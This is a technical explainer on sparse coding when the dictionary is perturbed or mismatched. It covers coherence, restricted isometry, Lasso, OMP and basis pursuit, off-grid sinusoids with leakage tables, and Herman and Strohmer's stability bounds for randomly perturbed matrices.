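# Sparse Coding with a Perturbed or Mismatched Dictionary

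## What a wrong dictionary does to a sparse code

Sparse coding describes data as a combination of a few building blocks, called atoms, from a large stock called a dictionary. A moment of recorded music might be the sum of five pure tones out of thousands, and a small patch of a photograph the sum of a few edges. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2014) traces the idea through statistics, where it was used to pick the few variables that matter in a regression, and through signal processing, where researchers spent years designing dictionaries of wavelets (short, localised waves) by hand. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, working in neuroscience, instead learned the dictionary from their data, patches of natural images.

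Most of the theory assumes that the dictionary is correct, which is rarely true in practice. Sensors have manufacturing tolerances, radio channel models rest on assumptions, and learned dictionaries are estimated from finite samples. It therefore matters how errors in the dictionary affect the code, and in particular whether they change which atoms seem to be present.

### Why sparsity is needed at all

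An observation x is a vector of d numbers. The true dictionary D* is a matrix with d rows and m columns, one column for each atom, and the model is

x = D* z*

where z* is the code, a list of m coefficients of which only k are nonzero. The positions of the nonzero coefficients are the support.

Computing x from z* takes one multiplication, but recovering z* from x is harder when there are more atoms than dimensions, because there are then only d equations for m unknowns. For example, the three atoms of length 1 in the plane at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.5, 0.866) and d₃ = (−0.5, 0.866). Since d₂ − d₃ equals d₁, the observation x = (1, 0) has the code (1 − t, t, −t) for any number t, including (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, −1). The textbook choice, the code with the smallest sum of squares, has t = 1/3 and uses all three atoms.

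Sparsity singles out one of these codes, because only t = 0 leaves a single nonzero coefficient. More generally, if two different k-sparse codes produced the same x, the dictionary would map their difference to zero, and that difference has at most 2k nonzero entries. So k-sparse codes are unique as long as every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent, and *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing* (2012) gives the condition as k < spark/2. The three atoms in the plane have spark 3, so a code with one active atom can be recovered. A code with two cannot, because other pairs of atoms can produce the same vector, as d₂ + d₃ and d₁ + 2d₃ do.

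In high dimensions the gain is large. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, give the example of a million atoms with 100 active at once. Methods that exploit sparsity need about 920 dimensions to find the active ones, while a purely linear readout needs about 20,000. (Both figures set the unknown constants in the bounds to one, so they are orders of magnitude.)

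### Coherence and restricted isometry

Computing the spark requires searching through subsets of atoms, which is infeasible for all but small dictionaries. Coherence is easier to compute. It is the largest absolute inner product between two different unit-length atoms, so it is 0 when all atoms are perpendicular and 1 when two of them coincide up to sign. In the three-atom dictionary, every pair has an inner product of 0.5 or −0.5, so the coherence μ is 0.5. Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, proves that a k-sparse code is unique whenever k < ½(1 + 1/μ). Here the right-hand side is 1.5, so the bound again guarantees uniqueness only for codes with at most one active atom.

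Some atoms must overlap when there are more atoms than dimensions. Coherence is at least √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))), which is the Welch bound. For three atoms in the plane the bound is 0.5, so the example dictionary is as spread out as possible. For 2,048 atoms in 512 dimensions it is about 0.038, so the coherence guarantee covers at most 13 active atoms even for the best possible dictionary. The spark condition could allow as many as 256. Coherence is a pessimistic measure because it depends only on the pair of atoms that overlap most.

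The restricted isometry constant measures the effect of groups of atoms instead. It is the smallest δ such that the dictionary multiplies the squared length of every k-sparse code by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. In the three-atom dictionary, the codes (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) both have squared length 2. The first produces a vector of squared length 3, a factor of 1.5, and the second produces one of squared length 1, a factor of 0.5. No two-atom code gives a factor further from 1, so δ is 0.5 for k = 2. For k = 3 it is 1, because the dictionary sends (1, −1, 1) to zero. Lu explains that recovering k-sparse codes depends on the constant for 2k because, as before, two codes must differ visibly after multiplication.

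### Three ways to compute the code

Even when the sparsest code is unique, finding it by brute force is NP-hard in general, so practical methods take a detour.

Basis pursuit minimizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, written ‖z‖₁, instead of the number of nonzero coefficients. It considers only codes whose misfit ‖x − D z‖ is at most a tolerance ε. In the three-atom example with ε = 0, the sum is |1 − t| + 2|t|, which is smallest at t = 0, the sparse answer.

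The Lasso puts both goals into one formula and minimises

½‖x − D z‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where λ sets the price of using coefficients. If the atoms are perpendicular and of length 1, the solution takes a single step, soft thresholding: compute the inner product of x with each atom, move each result towards zero by λ, and set to zero whatever was smaller than λ. With λ = 0.1, inner products of 1, 0.3 and −0.05 turn into coefficients of 0.9, 0.2 and 0. The price of a clean support is that the surviving coefficients come out too small.

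For other dictionaries the same step works if one repeats it. Daubechies, Defrise and De Mol (2004), in *An iterative thresholding algorithm for linear inverse problems with a sparsity constraint*, proved that the following iteration converges to a minimiser from any starting point:

z ← shrink( z + Dᵀ(x − D z)/C )

Here C is any number larger than the square of D's largest singular value, and "shrink" is soft thresholding by λ/C. Each iteration computes the residual left by the current code, adjusts the coefficients to reduce it, and shrinks the result.

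Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) builds the support one atom at a time, starting with the residual equal to x. At each step, it adds the atom most correlated with the residual, refits the coefficients of all chosen atoms by least squares, and computes a new residual. It stops after a set number of atoms or when the residual is small enough. Statisticians have used a close relative, forward selection, since about 1960.

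All three methods compare x with D z, where D is the dictionary the user supplies. In their standard form, none of them allows for errors in D.

### The error term

Write the supplied dictionary as D = D* + E, so that E holds the error in every atom. Then D* = D − E, and substituting this into the model gives

x = D z* − E z*

With the wrong dictionary D, even the true code z* misses the observation x by exactly E z*, where E is the error in the dictionary. If the sensor also adds noise e, the observation is x = D z* − E z* + e. In *General Deviants*, Herman and Strohmer (2009) call E z* multiplicative noise because the dictionary error is multiplied by the code. They knew of practically no earlier research on errors in the matrix.

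The error E z* grows in proportion to the code, while the noise e stays the same size, like the hiss of an amplifier when the music gets louder. Doubling the code therefore halves the ratio of e to the signal but leaves the ratio of E z* to the signal unchanged. Treating E z* as part of e and raising the tolerance a little ignores this difference.

Averaging repeated measurements does not remove E z* either. If a microphone records the same chord a thousand times, averaging the recordings cancels most of the hiss, because the hiss differs between takes. E z* remains because it is the same in every take, depending only on E and on which atoms are active and how strongly. Herman and Strohmer point out that this correlation with the signal makes multiplicative noise harder to analyse than additive noise.

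In basis pursuit, the tolerance ε must be at least ‖E z*‖ for the true code z* to be among the candidates. But ‖E z*‖ depends on z*, which is unknown.

### An atom that is 10 degrees off

A two-dimensional example is enough to show the damage. Let the true atoms be (1, 0) and (0, 1). The learned dictionary has the correct second atom, but its first atom is (0.985, 0.174), which is 10 degrees away from the true one. The observation is x = (1, 0), so its true code has coefficient 1 on the first atom and 0 on the second.

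To fit x exactly with the learned atoms, the first coefficient must satisfy 0.985a = 1, so a = 1.015. This leaves a vertical excess of 0.176, which the second atom must cancel with a coefficient of −0.176, so the code has two active atoms instead of one. For an error of θ degrees, the coefficients are 1/cos θ and −tan θ. When the angle is small, the first stays close to 1, while the second grows in magnitude roughly in proportion to the angle. If the first learned atom were tilted the other way, the second coefficient would be +0.176.

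An exact fit is a harsh test, and the sparse methods can do better:

| Method | First coefficient | Second coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| True code | 1 | 0 |
| Exact fit | 1.015 | −0.176 |
| Lasso, λ = 0.05 | 0.955 | −0.116 |
| Lasso, λ = 0.15 | 0.835 | 0 |
| OMP, stopped after one atom | 0.985 | 0 |

The Lasso iteration shows how the false atom enters the code. With λ = 0.05, C = 1.2 and a start from zero, the first pass gives the code (0.779, 0), which has the correct support. But the first learned atom adds a vertical component that x lacks. The second atom correlates with this discrepancy, so the second pass changes the code to (0.909, −0.071). Further passes bring the code to the values in the table.

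A larger λ removes the false atom but makes the first coefficient 17 percent too small. The λ required also depends on the signal. For x = (1, 0), the false atom disappears once λ reaches about 0.146. For x = (10, 0), λ must reach 1.46, which would set every coefficient in the weaker observation's code to zero. With additive noise of a known size, by contrast, a user can choose one λ for all signals.

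The user makes the same choice when setting OMP's stopping rule. After one atom, OMP has the right support and a residual about 17 percent as long as the signal. A user who knows that only one atom is active will stop there, but one who asks for a residual below 5 percent will get a second round, which adds the false atom and fits the signal exactly.

Besides adding a false atom, a wrong dictionary can make the code miss a true one. If the observation is instead x = (1, 0.176), both true atoms are active, the second one weakly. This vector points exactly along the learned first atom, so the exact fit is (1.015, 0) and the second atom is missing from the code. OMP would stop after one atom with zero residual, so a small residual is no evidence that the support is right.

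The mildest outcome is a wrong coefficient on a correct support. If the learned first atom had the right direction but a length of 1.2, the observation (1, 0) would get the coefficient 0.833, and the second atom's coefficient would stay at zero. A calibration measurement could correct this error. Missed and false atoms are more serious because they change what the data appear to contain. Raising the threshold to suppress false atoms tends to produce more missed ones.

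The standard quality measures of a dictionary, coherence and the restricted isometry constant, also fail to reveal the error, because they measure how well separated the atoms of D are from one another and not how far they lie from the atoms of D*. If both learned atoms are turned by 10 degrees, instead of only one of them, they are still perpendicular, so both measures are 0, the best possible value. But the code for x = (1, 0) is now (0.985, −0.174), and the false atom's coefficient is almost as large as before. Herman and Strohmer note more generally that a nonzero E can leave the restricted isometry constant unchanged.

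### What the user knows about E

With many active atoms, the size of the error term depends on the directions of the individual errors. Suppose 20 nearly perpendicular atoms are active, each with coefficient 1, and every learned atom is 10 degrees off. The signal has length about 4.5, and each atom contributes an error of length 0.174. If those errors point in unrelated directions, their sum has length 0.78, or 17 percent of the signal. If they all point the same way, it has length 3.5, or 78 percent. This difference is one reason Herman and Strohmer distinguish random from structured perturbations and note that knowing E explicitly can greatly improve on worst-case bounds.

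What the user knows about E varies widely between applications. Sometimes there is a formula for E, as when a tone falls between two frequencies of a fixed grid. In other cases the user has only a bound on its size, such as a guarantee that the matrix is within 5 percent of the true one, and must plan for the worst E within that bound. A statistical model gives more information than a bound. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse Recovery with Perturbed Dictionary* (2011) models the entries of E as independent Gaussian variables with a common variance. The user can then predict how large E z* will typically be for a given code, but not its direction.

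In other problems, E has thousands of entries but depends on only a few unknowns. For example, when the sensors in an array have unknown gains, one number per sensor determines the whole error. The method can then estimate the unknowns along with the code. Yang, Zhang and Xie (2011), in *Robustly Stable Signal Recovery in Compressed Sensing with Structured Matrix Perturbation*, showed that for perturbations with a suitable known structure, recovery is exact in the absence of noise if the signal is sparse enough relative to the size of the perturbation. A bound on the size of E alone could not guarantee this, because it does not distinguish the true dictionary from the many others equally close to the assumed one.

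In the extreme case, the user knows nothing about E because the dictionary is learned from the data and there is no D* to compare it with. Barin-Pacela and colleagues distinguish finding the code when the dictionary is known, which restricted isometry addresses, from finding the dictionary. In practice, each problem depends on the other. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, describe how errors in the inferred codes distort the next dictionary update and how a poor dictionary limits what any inference method can recover.

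Sparse autoencoders are in this last position. Researchers train these networks to break a language model's internal activations into interpretable features, but their atoms are only what *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls "candidate estimates" of the model's feature directions. A false atom can lead a researcher to conclude that the model represents a concept when it does not, and a missed atom can hide a concept that the model does represent.

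## A sinusoid between two grid frequencies

A formula sometimes gives the dictionary error exactly, and the standard example is a pure tone. The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) describes N samples as a sum of N tones, which complete 0, 1, 2 and so on up to N − 1 cycles over the recording. These tones are the dictionary's atoms, and their frequencies form a grid. A tone that completes 10.5 cycles lies between two grid frequencies, so no atom matches it. This is called basis mismatch, because the signal is sparse in a different basis from the one the decoder uses.

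Whether a tone is on the grid depends partly on the length of the recording. A tone that completes exactly 10 cycles in 64 samples completes about 10.47 in 67. *Reconciling Compressive Sampling Systems for Spectrally-sparse Continuous-time Signals* (Lexa, Davies and Thompson, 2011) points out that a signal with a sparse Fourier expansion over one observation window may not have one over a slightly different window.

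### The leakage kernel

Take a complex sinusoid, which makes the algebra simpler than a real sine wave does, and scale it to length 1:

x(n) = exp(2πi f n/N) / √N, for n = 0, 1, …, N − 1

Here f is the number of cycles in the recording, whole or fractional. Atom k follows the same formula with the whole number k in place of f, and engineers call k a bin. Since the atoms are perpendicular and have length 1, the coefficient of bin k is the inner product of atom k with the signal:

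c_k = (1/N) Σ exp(2πi u n/N), where u = f − k

This is a geometric series, and its sum is (1/N)(exp(2πiu) − 1)/(exp(2πiu/N) − 1). Because |exp(iφ) − 1| equals 2|sin(φ/2)|, the magnitude of the coefficient is

|c_k| = |sin(πu)| / (N |sin(πu/N)|)

Mathematicians know this function as the Dirichlet kernel. In spectrum analysis it describes leakage, the spread of one tone's energy over many bins.

If f is a whole number, the ratio is zero in every bin except the matching one, where it tends to 1 as u goes to 0, so the code has a single nonzero coefficient. For any other f, the numerator is nonzero and the same in every bin, because the bins are whole numbers apart. Only the denominator varies. At distances much smaller than N, it is close to π|u|, so the coefficients fall off as one over the distance.

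With N = 64, the magnitudes near a tone at 10, 10.25 or 10.5 cycles are:

| Bin | Tone at 10 | Tone at 10.25 | Tone at 10.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.128 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.212 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.637 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.637 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.129 | 0.212 |
| 13 | 0 | 0.082 | 0.128 |
| Smallest of all 64 | 0 | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| Sum of all 64 | 1 | 2.86 | 3.61 |

So a single tone gets a code with 64 nonzero entries, and because the DFT atoms form a basis, no other code fits the samples exactly. The angle between the tone and the nearest atom is 26 degrees when the tone is a quarter of a cell from the nearest grid frequency and 50 degrees when it is half a cell away, far more than the 10 degrees in the two-atom example.

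The leaked energy is concentrated near the tone but has a long tail. When the tone is midway between two bins, those two bins hold 81 percent of the energy and the nearest eight hold 95 percent. Reaching 99 percent takes 32 bins, half the dictionary. Running OMP until the residual's norm is below 10 percent of the signal's norm therefore selects 32 atoms for one tone.

The Lasso's thresholding shortens the list of nonzero coefficients but also shrinks those that remain. Only bins 10 and 11 remain once λ reaches 0.212, and by then their coefficients have shrunk from 0.637 to about 0.42. No value of λ leaves exactly one bin, because these two coefficients are equal in size and reach zero together. Leakage can also hide a real tone. A weak tone exactly on bin 21, with a coefficient of 0.03, is slightly smaller than the 0.032 that the tone at 10.5 leaks there, and the two nearly cancel if their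 phases are opposite.

### A bound that grows with N

Compressed sensing relies on sparsity more heavily than ordinary spectrum analysis does. The user records fewer than N numbers, each a weighted sum of the samples, and relies on the code having few nonzero entries to make up for the missing data. In *Sensitivity to basis mismatch in compressed sensing*, Chi, Pezeshki and colleagues (2010) examined what happens to basis pursuit when the grid makes that assumption fail. Chi, Scharf and colleagues (2011) argue in the longer journal version, *Sensitivity to Basis Mismatch in Compressed Sensing*, that "no physical field is sparse in the DFT basis", however fine the grid.

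Chi and colleagues compare a signal's code z* in the true basis D* with its code c in the assumed basis D. These satisfy c = Ψz*, where Ψ = D⁻¹D*. With no mismatch, Ψ is the identity matrix I, so they write it as I plus an error matrix. Here Δ denotes that error matrix, since E already stands for D − D*. The two are related by Δ = −D⁻¹E.

The quantity to bound is the k-term approximation error σ_k(c): the sum of the absolute values left over after keeping the k largest entries of c. Suppose no entry of Δ exceeds β in magnitude. Each entry of Δz* is a sum of products of Δ's entries with those of z*, so it is at most β‖z*‖₁. Now keep the k positions where z* is largest. Each of the other N − k entries of c consists of whatever z* has there plus at most β‖z*‖₁, which gives

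σ_k(c) ≤ σ_k(z*) + (N − k) β ‖z*‖₁

If z* has only k nonzero entries, the first term on the right is zero and the bound comes entirely from the mismatch. Chi and colleagues show that some error matrix reaches the bound. In that worst case, every entry of Δ has magnitude β and all the contributions add in phase.

The step to basis pursuit uses a standard guarantee, which Candès, Eldar and colleagues (2010) quote in *Compressed Sensing with Coherent and Redundant Dictionaries*. If the restricted isometry constant for 2k-sparse codes is below √2 − 1, or about 0.414, the distance between the recovered code and c is at most C₀σ_k(c)/√k plus a multiple of the noise level. Here C₀ is a constant that depends on the measurement matrix. Inserting the bound on σ_k(c) gives an error of at most

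C₀ (σ_k(z*) + (N − k) β ‖z*‖₁)/√k

when there is no noise. Chi and colleagues derive bounds for basis pursuit with the same linear growth in N and in β.

For the tone halfway between two grid frequencies, N = 64, k = 1 and ‖z*‖₁ = 1. The phase of each atom is a convention. With the most favourable choice, the largest entry of Δ is the leakage into the neighbouring bin, so β = 0.637. The bound on σ₁(c) is then 63 × 0.637 ≈ 40, while the true value, from the table, is 3.61 − 0.64 = 2.97.

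At half a cell, the theorem's bound of 40 adds no information. For any 64 numbers whose squares add up to 1, the sum of all but the largest is at most 63/8, or about 7.9, so this lower ceiling already holds for every unit-norm signal, including pure noise. The theorem's bound drops below that ceiling only when β is under 1/8, which requires the tone to lie within about 0.11 of a cell of a grid frequency. For larger offsets, the theorem leaves open whether basis pursuit fails.

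The gap widens as the recording gets longer:

| N | True σ₁ at half a cell | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.97 | 40 |
| 256 | 3.86 | 162 |
| 1,024 | 4.74 | 651 |
| 4,096 | 5.62 | 2,607 |

The bound grows in proportion to N because it is calculated as if every bin received as much leakage as the worst one. Actual leakage falls off as one over the distance from the sinusoid's frequency, so its sum grows only logarithmically. When the sinusoid is halfway between two grid frequencies, the coefficients' magnitudes add up to about (2/π)(ln N + 1.51), so each doubling of N adds 0.44. The linear growth comes from the worst error matrix with entries up to β, which shifting a frequency does not produce.

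Even with the true leakage, the guarantee is weak. With k = 1 the error bound is 2.97 C₀, while an estimate of zero has an error of only 1. Allowing 16 active bins lowers the bound to 0.26 C₀, but the measurements must then preserve the lengths of all codes with up to 32 active atoms, even though the signal is a single off-grid tone.

### Two tones at 9.25 and 9.75

Chi and colleagues report more direct evidence of harm from numerical examples, in which mismatch considerably degraded recovery from compressed measurements at problem sizes common in radar and sonar. A small example shows how a fixed grid can waste information in the data. It compares basis pursuit on the DFT grid with linear prediction, an older method, on 64 noiseless samples of two tones at 9.25 and 9.75 cycles.

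Linear prediction uses no grid. Each sample of a single tone equals the previous sample multiplied by a fixed complex number w, whose angle gives the frequency. With two tones, every sample is a combination of the two before it:

x(n) = a₁ x(n − 1) + a₂ x(n − 2)

The weights a₁ and a₂ depend only on the two frequencies. The user fits them to the data and solves w² − a₁w − a₂ = 0. The two roots give the two frequencies, exactly if the data has no noise.

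Basis pursuit instead spreads the tones over many bins. With 64 noiseless measurements and an invertible measurement matrix, only one code fits the data, and that code is the leaky Fourier spectrum. With fewer measurements, many codes fit, and basis pursuit returns the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, even though the actual signal's code is no longer sparse.

The quarter-cell column of the leakage table gives the heights of the main peaks. If both tones have amplitude 1, bins 9 and 10 each receive 0.90 from the nearer tone and 0.30 from the other, and each total is between 0.6 and 1.2, depending on the phases. The two largest peaks of the spectrum are therefore a full cell apart, although the tones are only half a cell apart.

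That spacing makes this a hard case because one cell is the Rayleigh length, the classical limit on how close two frequencies can be before a Fourier method stops separating them. The example therefore combines a resolution problem with a grid problem. It also favors linear prediction, which needs evenly spaced samples and a known number of tones, and is guaranteed to be exact only when the data are noiseless. Still, the data contain enough information to find both frequencies, and basis pursuit can't use it because its grid is fixed.

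### Why a finer grid is not a simple cure

Recording for longer does not generally reduce the gridding error, even though it makes the grid finer and keeps the atoms perpendicular. The kernel depends on the offset measured in cells of the new grid, and with 6,400 samples a tone of arbitrary frequency is as likely to fall near the middle of a cell as with 64. *Super-Resolution by Compressive Sensing Algorithms* (2012) makes a similar point about imaging, where resolving a finer grid requires more bandwidth, which brings the gridding error back to its original level.

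The other option is to keep the recording and add atoms between the existing ones, which Nichols (2014), in *Reducing Basis Mismatch in Harmonic Signal Recovery via Alternating Convex Search*, describes as the straightforward approach. With a refinement factor F, the grid has F atoms per original cell and no tone is further than 1/(2F) of a cell from an atom. The leakage kernel also gives the inner product between neighbouring atoms, if u is set to 1/F. For N = 64 this yields:

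| Refinement F | Largest misfit with one atom | Coherence | Angle between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0 | 90° |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.637 | 50° |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.900 | 26° |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.984 | 10° |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.996 | 5° |

The misfit is the length of the residual when the best single atom approximates a tone of length 1. It falls roughly as 1/F, and Fannjiang and Liao (2011), in *Coherence-Pattern Guided Compressive Sensing with Unresolved Grids*, found the same rate in their own test. But increasing F also makes neighboring atoms more similar. At F = 2, the coherence guarantee k < ½(1 + 1/μ) already covers only one active atom. Davenport, Needell and Wakin (2012), in *Signal Space CoSaMP for Sparse Recovery with Redundant Dictionaries*, note that the doubled grid's restricted isometry constant must exceed 0.63, well outside the range in which the known recovery theorems apply.

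Stronger refinement makes the computation numerically unstable. Fannjiang and Liao examined a matrix with 100 rows and 4,000 columns, built with F = 20, in which every atom overlaps strongly with about 30 neighbours. A submatrix of 30 such atoms easily has a condition number above 10¹⁵. The condition number is the largest factor by which solving for the coefficients can magnify a relative error in the data, so with a condition number this large, even rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic can ruin the answer.

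A finer grid also changes the kind of support error that occurs. For a tone midway between two atoms of the F = 4 grid, one atom leaves a residual of 22 percent, but both together, each with a coefficient of about 0.51, leave only 2.3 percent. The code then contains two tones where the signal has one, though both are within an eighth of a cell of the true frequency. At F = 20, replacing an atom by its neighbour changes the signal by only 9 percent of its length, so moderate noise can make the wrong atom fit better. This is a clear improvement over false atoms scattered across the whole spectrum if an error of a twentieth of a cell is harmless, but it does not help someone who needs to count the tones.

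These difficulties arise mostly when neighbouring atoms are active together. Greedy methods that exclude the neighbours of atoms already chosen can use very fine grids when the tones are far apart. Atomic norm methods use no grid. *Compressed Sensing off the Grid* (2012) proves recovery of well-separated frequencies from a continuous dictionary that is "not incoherent at all".

### Good signals from bad codes

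Many users do not need the frequencies. Playing back a recording, for example, requires only the samples, which the 64 leaky coefficients of the tone at 10.5 reproduce perfectly. Candès and colleagues answer the coherence problem by distinguishing between recovering a signal and recovering its coefficients. If two atoms are identical, nobody can tell which one produced a signal, but the signal is the same in either case.

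Their method, ℓ1-analysis, searches over signals instead of codes. Among all signals that agree with the measurements, it picks the one whose inner products with the atoms have the smallest absolute sum. They prove that with random Gaussian measurements the error in the signal is at most a multiple of the noise plus a multiple of σ_s/√s, where σ_s is the sum of the absolute inner products outside the s largest. This guarantee needs on the order of s log(m/s) measurements for a dictionary of m atoms. It holds for any tight frame (an overcomplete dictionary whose inner products preserve a signal's energy), however coherent the atoms are.

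For tones, the result is useful only if the inner products decay quickly. Candès and colleagues state that they do, and add in a footnote that in practice one applies a smooth window that fades the recording in and out. Without a window, the third-nearest pair of DFT bins to a tone halfway between two bins has 20 percent of the magnitude of the nearest pair. A Hann window, which follows a raised cosine, reduces that to about 3 percent, but a tone exactly on the grid then occupies three bins instead of one.

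In *Spectral Compressive Sensing with Polar Interpolation*, Fyhn, Dadkhahi and Duarte (2013) generated signals of 100 samples from four tones at random frequencies, at least one cell apart, and used a grid with five atoms per cell. The coefficients from basis pursuit were not sparse and did not match the true frequencies, but the reconstructed signal was accurate. MUSIC, a classical method for estimating frequencies from samples, found the tones adequately from that signal, so the coefficients still contained the information needed to estimate the frequencies.

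A fine grid can also make the signal itself harder to recover. In *Mismatch and resolution in compressive imaging*, Fannjiang and Liao (2011) tested ℓ1-analysis on ten widely separated tones with F = 20. Each tone had large inner products with about 40 atoms, or about 400 in total, and the method needed more than 200 measurements to reconstruct a 200-sample signal accurately. They expect its performance to worsen on finer grids because the number of large inner products grows in proportion to F.

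### Errors that remain when the noise is gone

Mismatch distorts the amplitudes even when the support is right. If the user knows that bin 10 is the correct choice for the tone at 10.25, the best coefficient for that bin still has magnitude 0.90 instead of 1, and reducing the sensor noise does not change this.

Bernhardt, Boyer and colleagues (2016), in *Compressed Sensing with Basis Mismatch*, measured the effect using the Bayesian mean square error, which averages the squared error over a probability distribution of the unknowns. For standard methods such as OMP and basis pursuit, this error stops falling once the noise is low, even when the support is known perfectly. They also derived the Bayesian Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the error of any estimator, for a dictionary with unstructured errors. This bound shows the same plateau.

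A rough calculation explains the plateau. If the entries of E are independent with variance s², and the k active coefficients have variance v, then the errors in the dictionary add an error of variance ks²v to each measurement, even without noise. Doubling the number of active atoms doubles this variance, and halving the errors in the dictionary cuts it to a quarter.

The plateau depends on the errors being unstructured. For an off-grid tone, one unknown number, the offset, determines the whole error. As the noise disappears, the data determine the offset, so linear prediction can be exact. Bernhardt, Boyer and colleagues (2015), in *Compressed sensing with uncertainty. The Bayesian estimation perspective*, accordingly found different error bounds for off-grid signals and generic basis mismatch, although the two become similar in very large systems. For structured mismatch, the 2016 paper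 adds a correction step that considerably reduces the bias in the amplitudes estimated by any sparse method, without access to the true dictionary.

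## Basis pursuit with a randomly perturbed matrix

The dictionary error caused by a frequency grid has an exact formula, but often the user knows only roughly how large the error is. Herman and Strohmer analysed basis pursuit for this case and found that, if the perturbation is small enough, the resulting error in the code is at worst roughly proportional to it.

### Measuring the perturbation

The usual measure of a matrix's size is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it lengthens any vector. A k-sparse code involves only k columns of E, so Herman and Strohmer use the largest spectral norm of any submatrix with k columns, written here as ‖E‖_k. They divide it by the same norm of the true dictionary to get the relative perturbation:

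ρ_k = ‖E‖_k / ‖D*‖_k

Computing this ratio exactly is infeasible for a large dictionary, because 512 atoms have about 3 × 10²⁰ subsets of ten. The spectral norm of the whole matrix E is an upper bound on the numerator.

Like the length of E z*, ρ_k depends on the directions of the errors. Suppose the atoms are nearly perpendicular and each is off by 5 percent of its length. Then ρ_k stays close to 5 percent when the errors are independent and random in a high-dimensional space, but reaches 16 percent for 10 atoms when the errors all point the same way.

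### The perturbed restricted isometry constant

Suppose D* has restricted isometry constant δ for k-sparse codes. The triangle inequality limits how much longer D = D* + E can make such a code z:

‖D z‖ ≤ ‖D* z‖ + ‖E z‖ ≤ √(1 + δ) ‖z‖ + ‖E‖_k ‖z‖

By the definition of δ, ‖D*‖_k is at most √(1 + δ), so ‖E‖_k is at most ρ√(1 + δ). Substituting this and squaring gives

‖D z‖² ≤ (1 + δ)(1 + ρ)² ‖z‖²

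The triangle inequality also limits how much D can shorten a code, to a factor of √(1 − δ) − ρ√(1 + δ). After squaring, this factor is never further from 1 than the upper one is. The restricted isometry constant of D is therefore at most

δ̂ = (1 + δ)(1 + ρ)² − 1

In Herman and Strohmer's example, δ is 0.100 and the perturbation is 5 percent. The upper factor is 1.1 × 1.1025 = 1.213 and the lower one is 0.803, so D's constant is at most 0.213.

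The bound is exact when E is a positive multiple of D*, so that every atom has the right direction but is 5 percent too long. With noiseless data and zero tolerance, this error leaves the support unchanged and only makes the coefficients about 5 percent too small. The formula therefore does not measure the damage to the code, but the next theorem depends on it.

### The stability theorem

To bound the error in the code, Herman and Strohmer treat E z* as noise of limited size. Restricted isometry lets the user set a sufficient tolerance without knowing the code, because a sparse code cannot be much longer than the signal it produces: ‖z*‖ ≤ ‖D* z*‖/√(1 − δ). It follows that

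‖E z*‖ ≤ κ ρ_k ‖D* z*‖, where κ = √(1 + δ)/√(1 − δ)

Without sensor noise, D* z* is the observation x, whose norm the user knows. For δ = 0.100 and a 5 percent perturbation, a tolerance of 5.5 percent of ‖x‖ is enough. With sensor noise e, the user adds a bound on ‖e‖ to this tolerance.

The true code z* now satisfies the constraint, so basis pursuit returns a code ẑ that satisfies it too and has an ℓ1 norm no larger than that of z*. Let h = ẑ − z*. Since D z* and D ẑ both lie within the tolerance ε of x, the length of D h is at most 2ε. At least half of the ℓ1 norm of h lies on the k positions where z* is active, because the ℓ1 norm of ẑ is no larger than that of z*. Restricted isometry prevents D from shrinking such a concentrated vector very much, so h must be short as well.

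For a k-sparse code, this argument gives

‖ẑ − z*‖ ≤ C₁ (κ ρ_k ‖D* z*‖ + ‖e‖)

C₁ = 4√(1 + δ)(1 + ρ) / (1 − (√2 + 1) δ̂)

where δ, ρ and δ̂ in C₁ are the values for 2k-sparse codes. If the true code also has a tail of small coefficients, the bound gains a term C₀/√k times the tail's absolute sum.

In the example, the perturbation raises C₁ from 5.53 to 9.06 and C₀ from 2.75 to 4.47. The table extends the calculation to other perturbations, with δ = 0.100 throughout and no sensor noise:

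| Perturbation | Bound on D's constant | C₁ | Error bound as a multiple of ‖x‖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 5.53 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.122 | 6.01 | 0.07 |
| 5% | 0.213 | 9.06 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.331 | 23.0 | 2.5 |
| 13% | 0.405 | 204 | 29 |

The bound is close to linear only for small perturbations. Above about 7.5 percent, it exceeds the error of an all-zeros estimate.

The denominator of C₁ must be positive, which requires (1 + δ)(1 + ρ)² < √2. Even for a perfect matrix with δ = 0, the perturbation must stay below 2^(1/4) − 1, or about 19 percent. The limit falls to 13 percent for δ = 0.1 and 4 percent for δ = 0.3. The same trade-off appears in Herman and Strohmer's second example, where δ = 0.200 and a perturbation of only 1 percent gives C₁ = 9.64, slightly worse than the value for a 5 percent perturbation of the better matrix. Users can rarely check these bounds, because restricted isometry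 constants are as hard to compute as ρ_k.

### The simulation

Herman and Strohmer stress that their constants describe worst cases, and their simulation gave much smaller errors. In each trial they drew a 128 by 512 matrix with Gaussian entries, scaled so that the atoms had length 1 on average, and added a Gaussian perturbation whose spectral norm was 1, 5 or 10 percent of the matrix's. The code had k nonzero coefficients, drawn from a normal distribution. They computed the observation with the original matrix, without sensor noise, and gave basis pursuit the perturbed one. They ran 100 trials for each k from 1 to 64.

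With 10 active atoms, the average error relative to the length of the code was:

| Perturbation | Relative error |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0097 |
| 5% | 0.049 |
| 10% | 0.097 |

The error was roughly proportional to the perturbation for every k up to 30. Herman and Strohmer regard this as essentially confirming their theorem, but the theorem does not apply to these matrices at k = 10, where it requires a restricted isometry constant below 0.414 for sets of 20 columns. A typical set of 20 columns from a Gaussian matrix with 128 rows already multiplies the squared length of some code by about 1.8, so the constant is above 0.8. The linear relationship evidently holds well outside the theorem's conditions.

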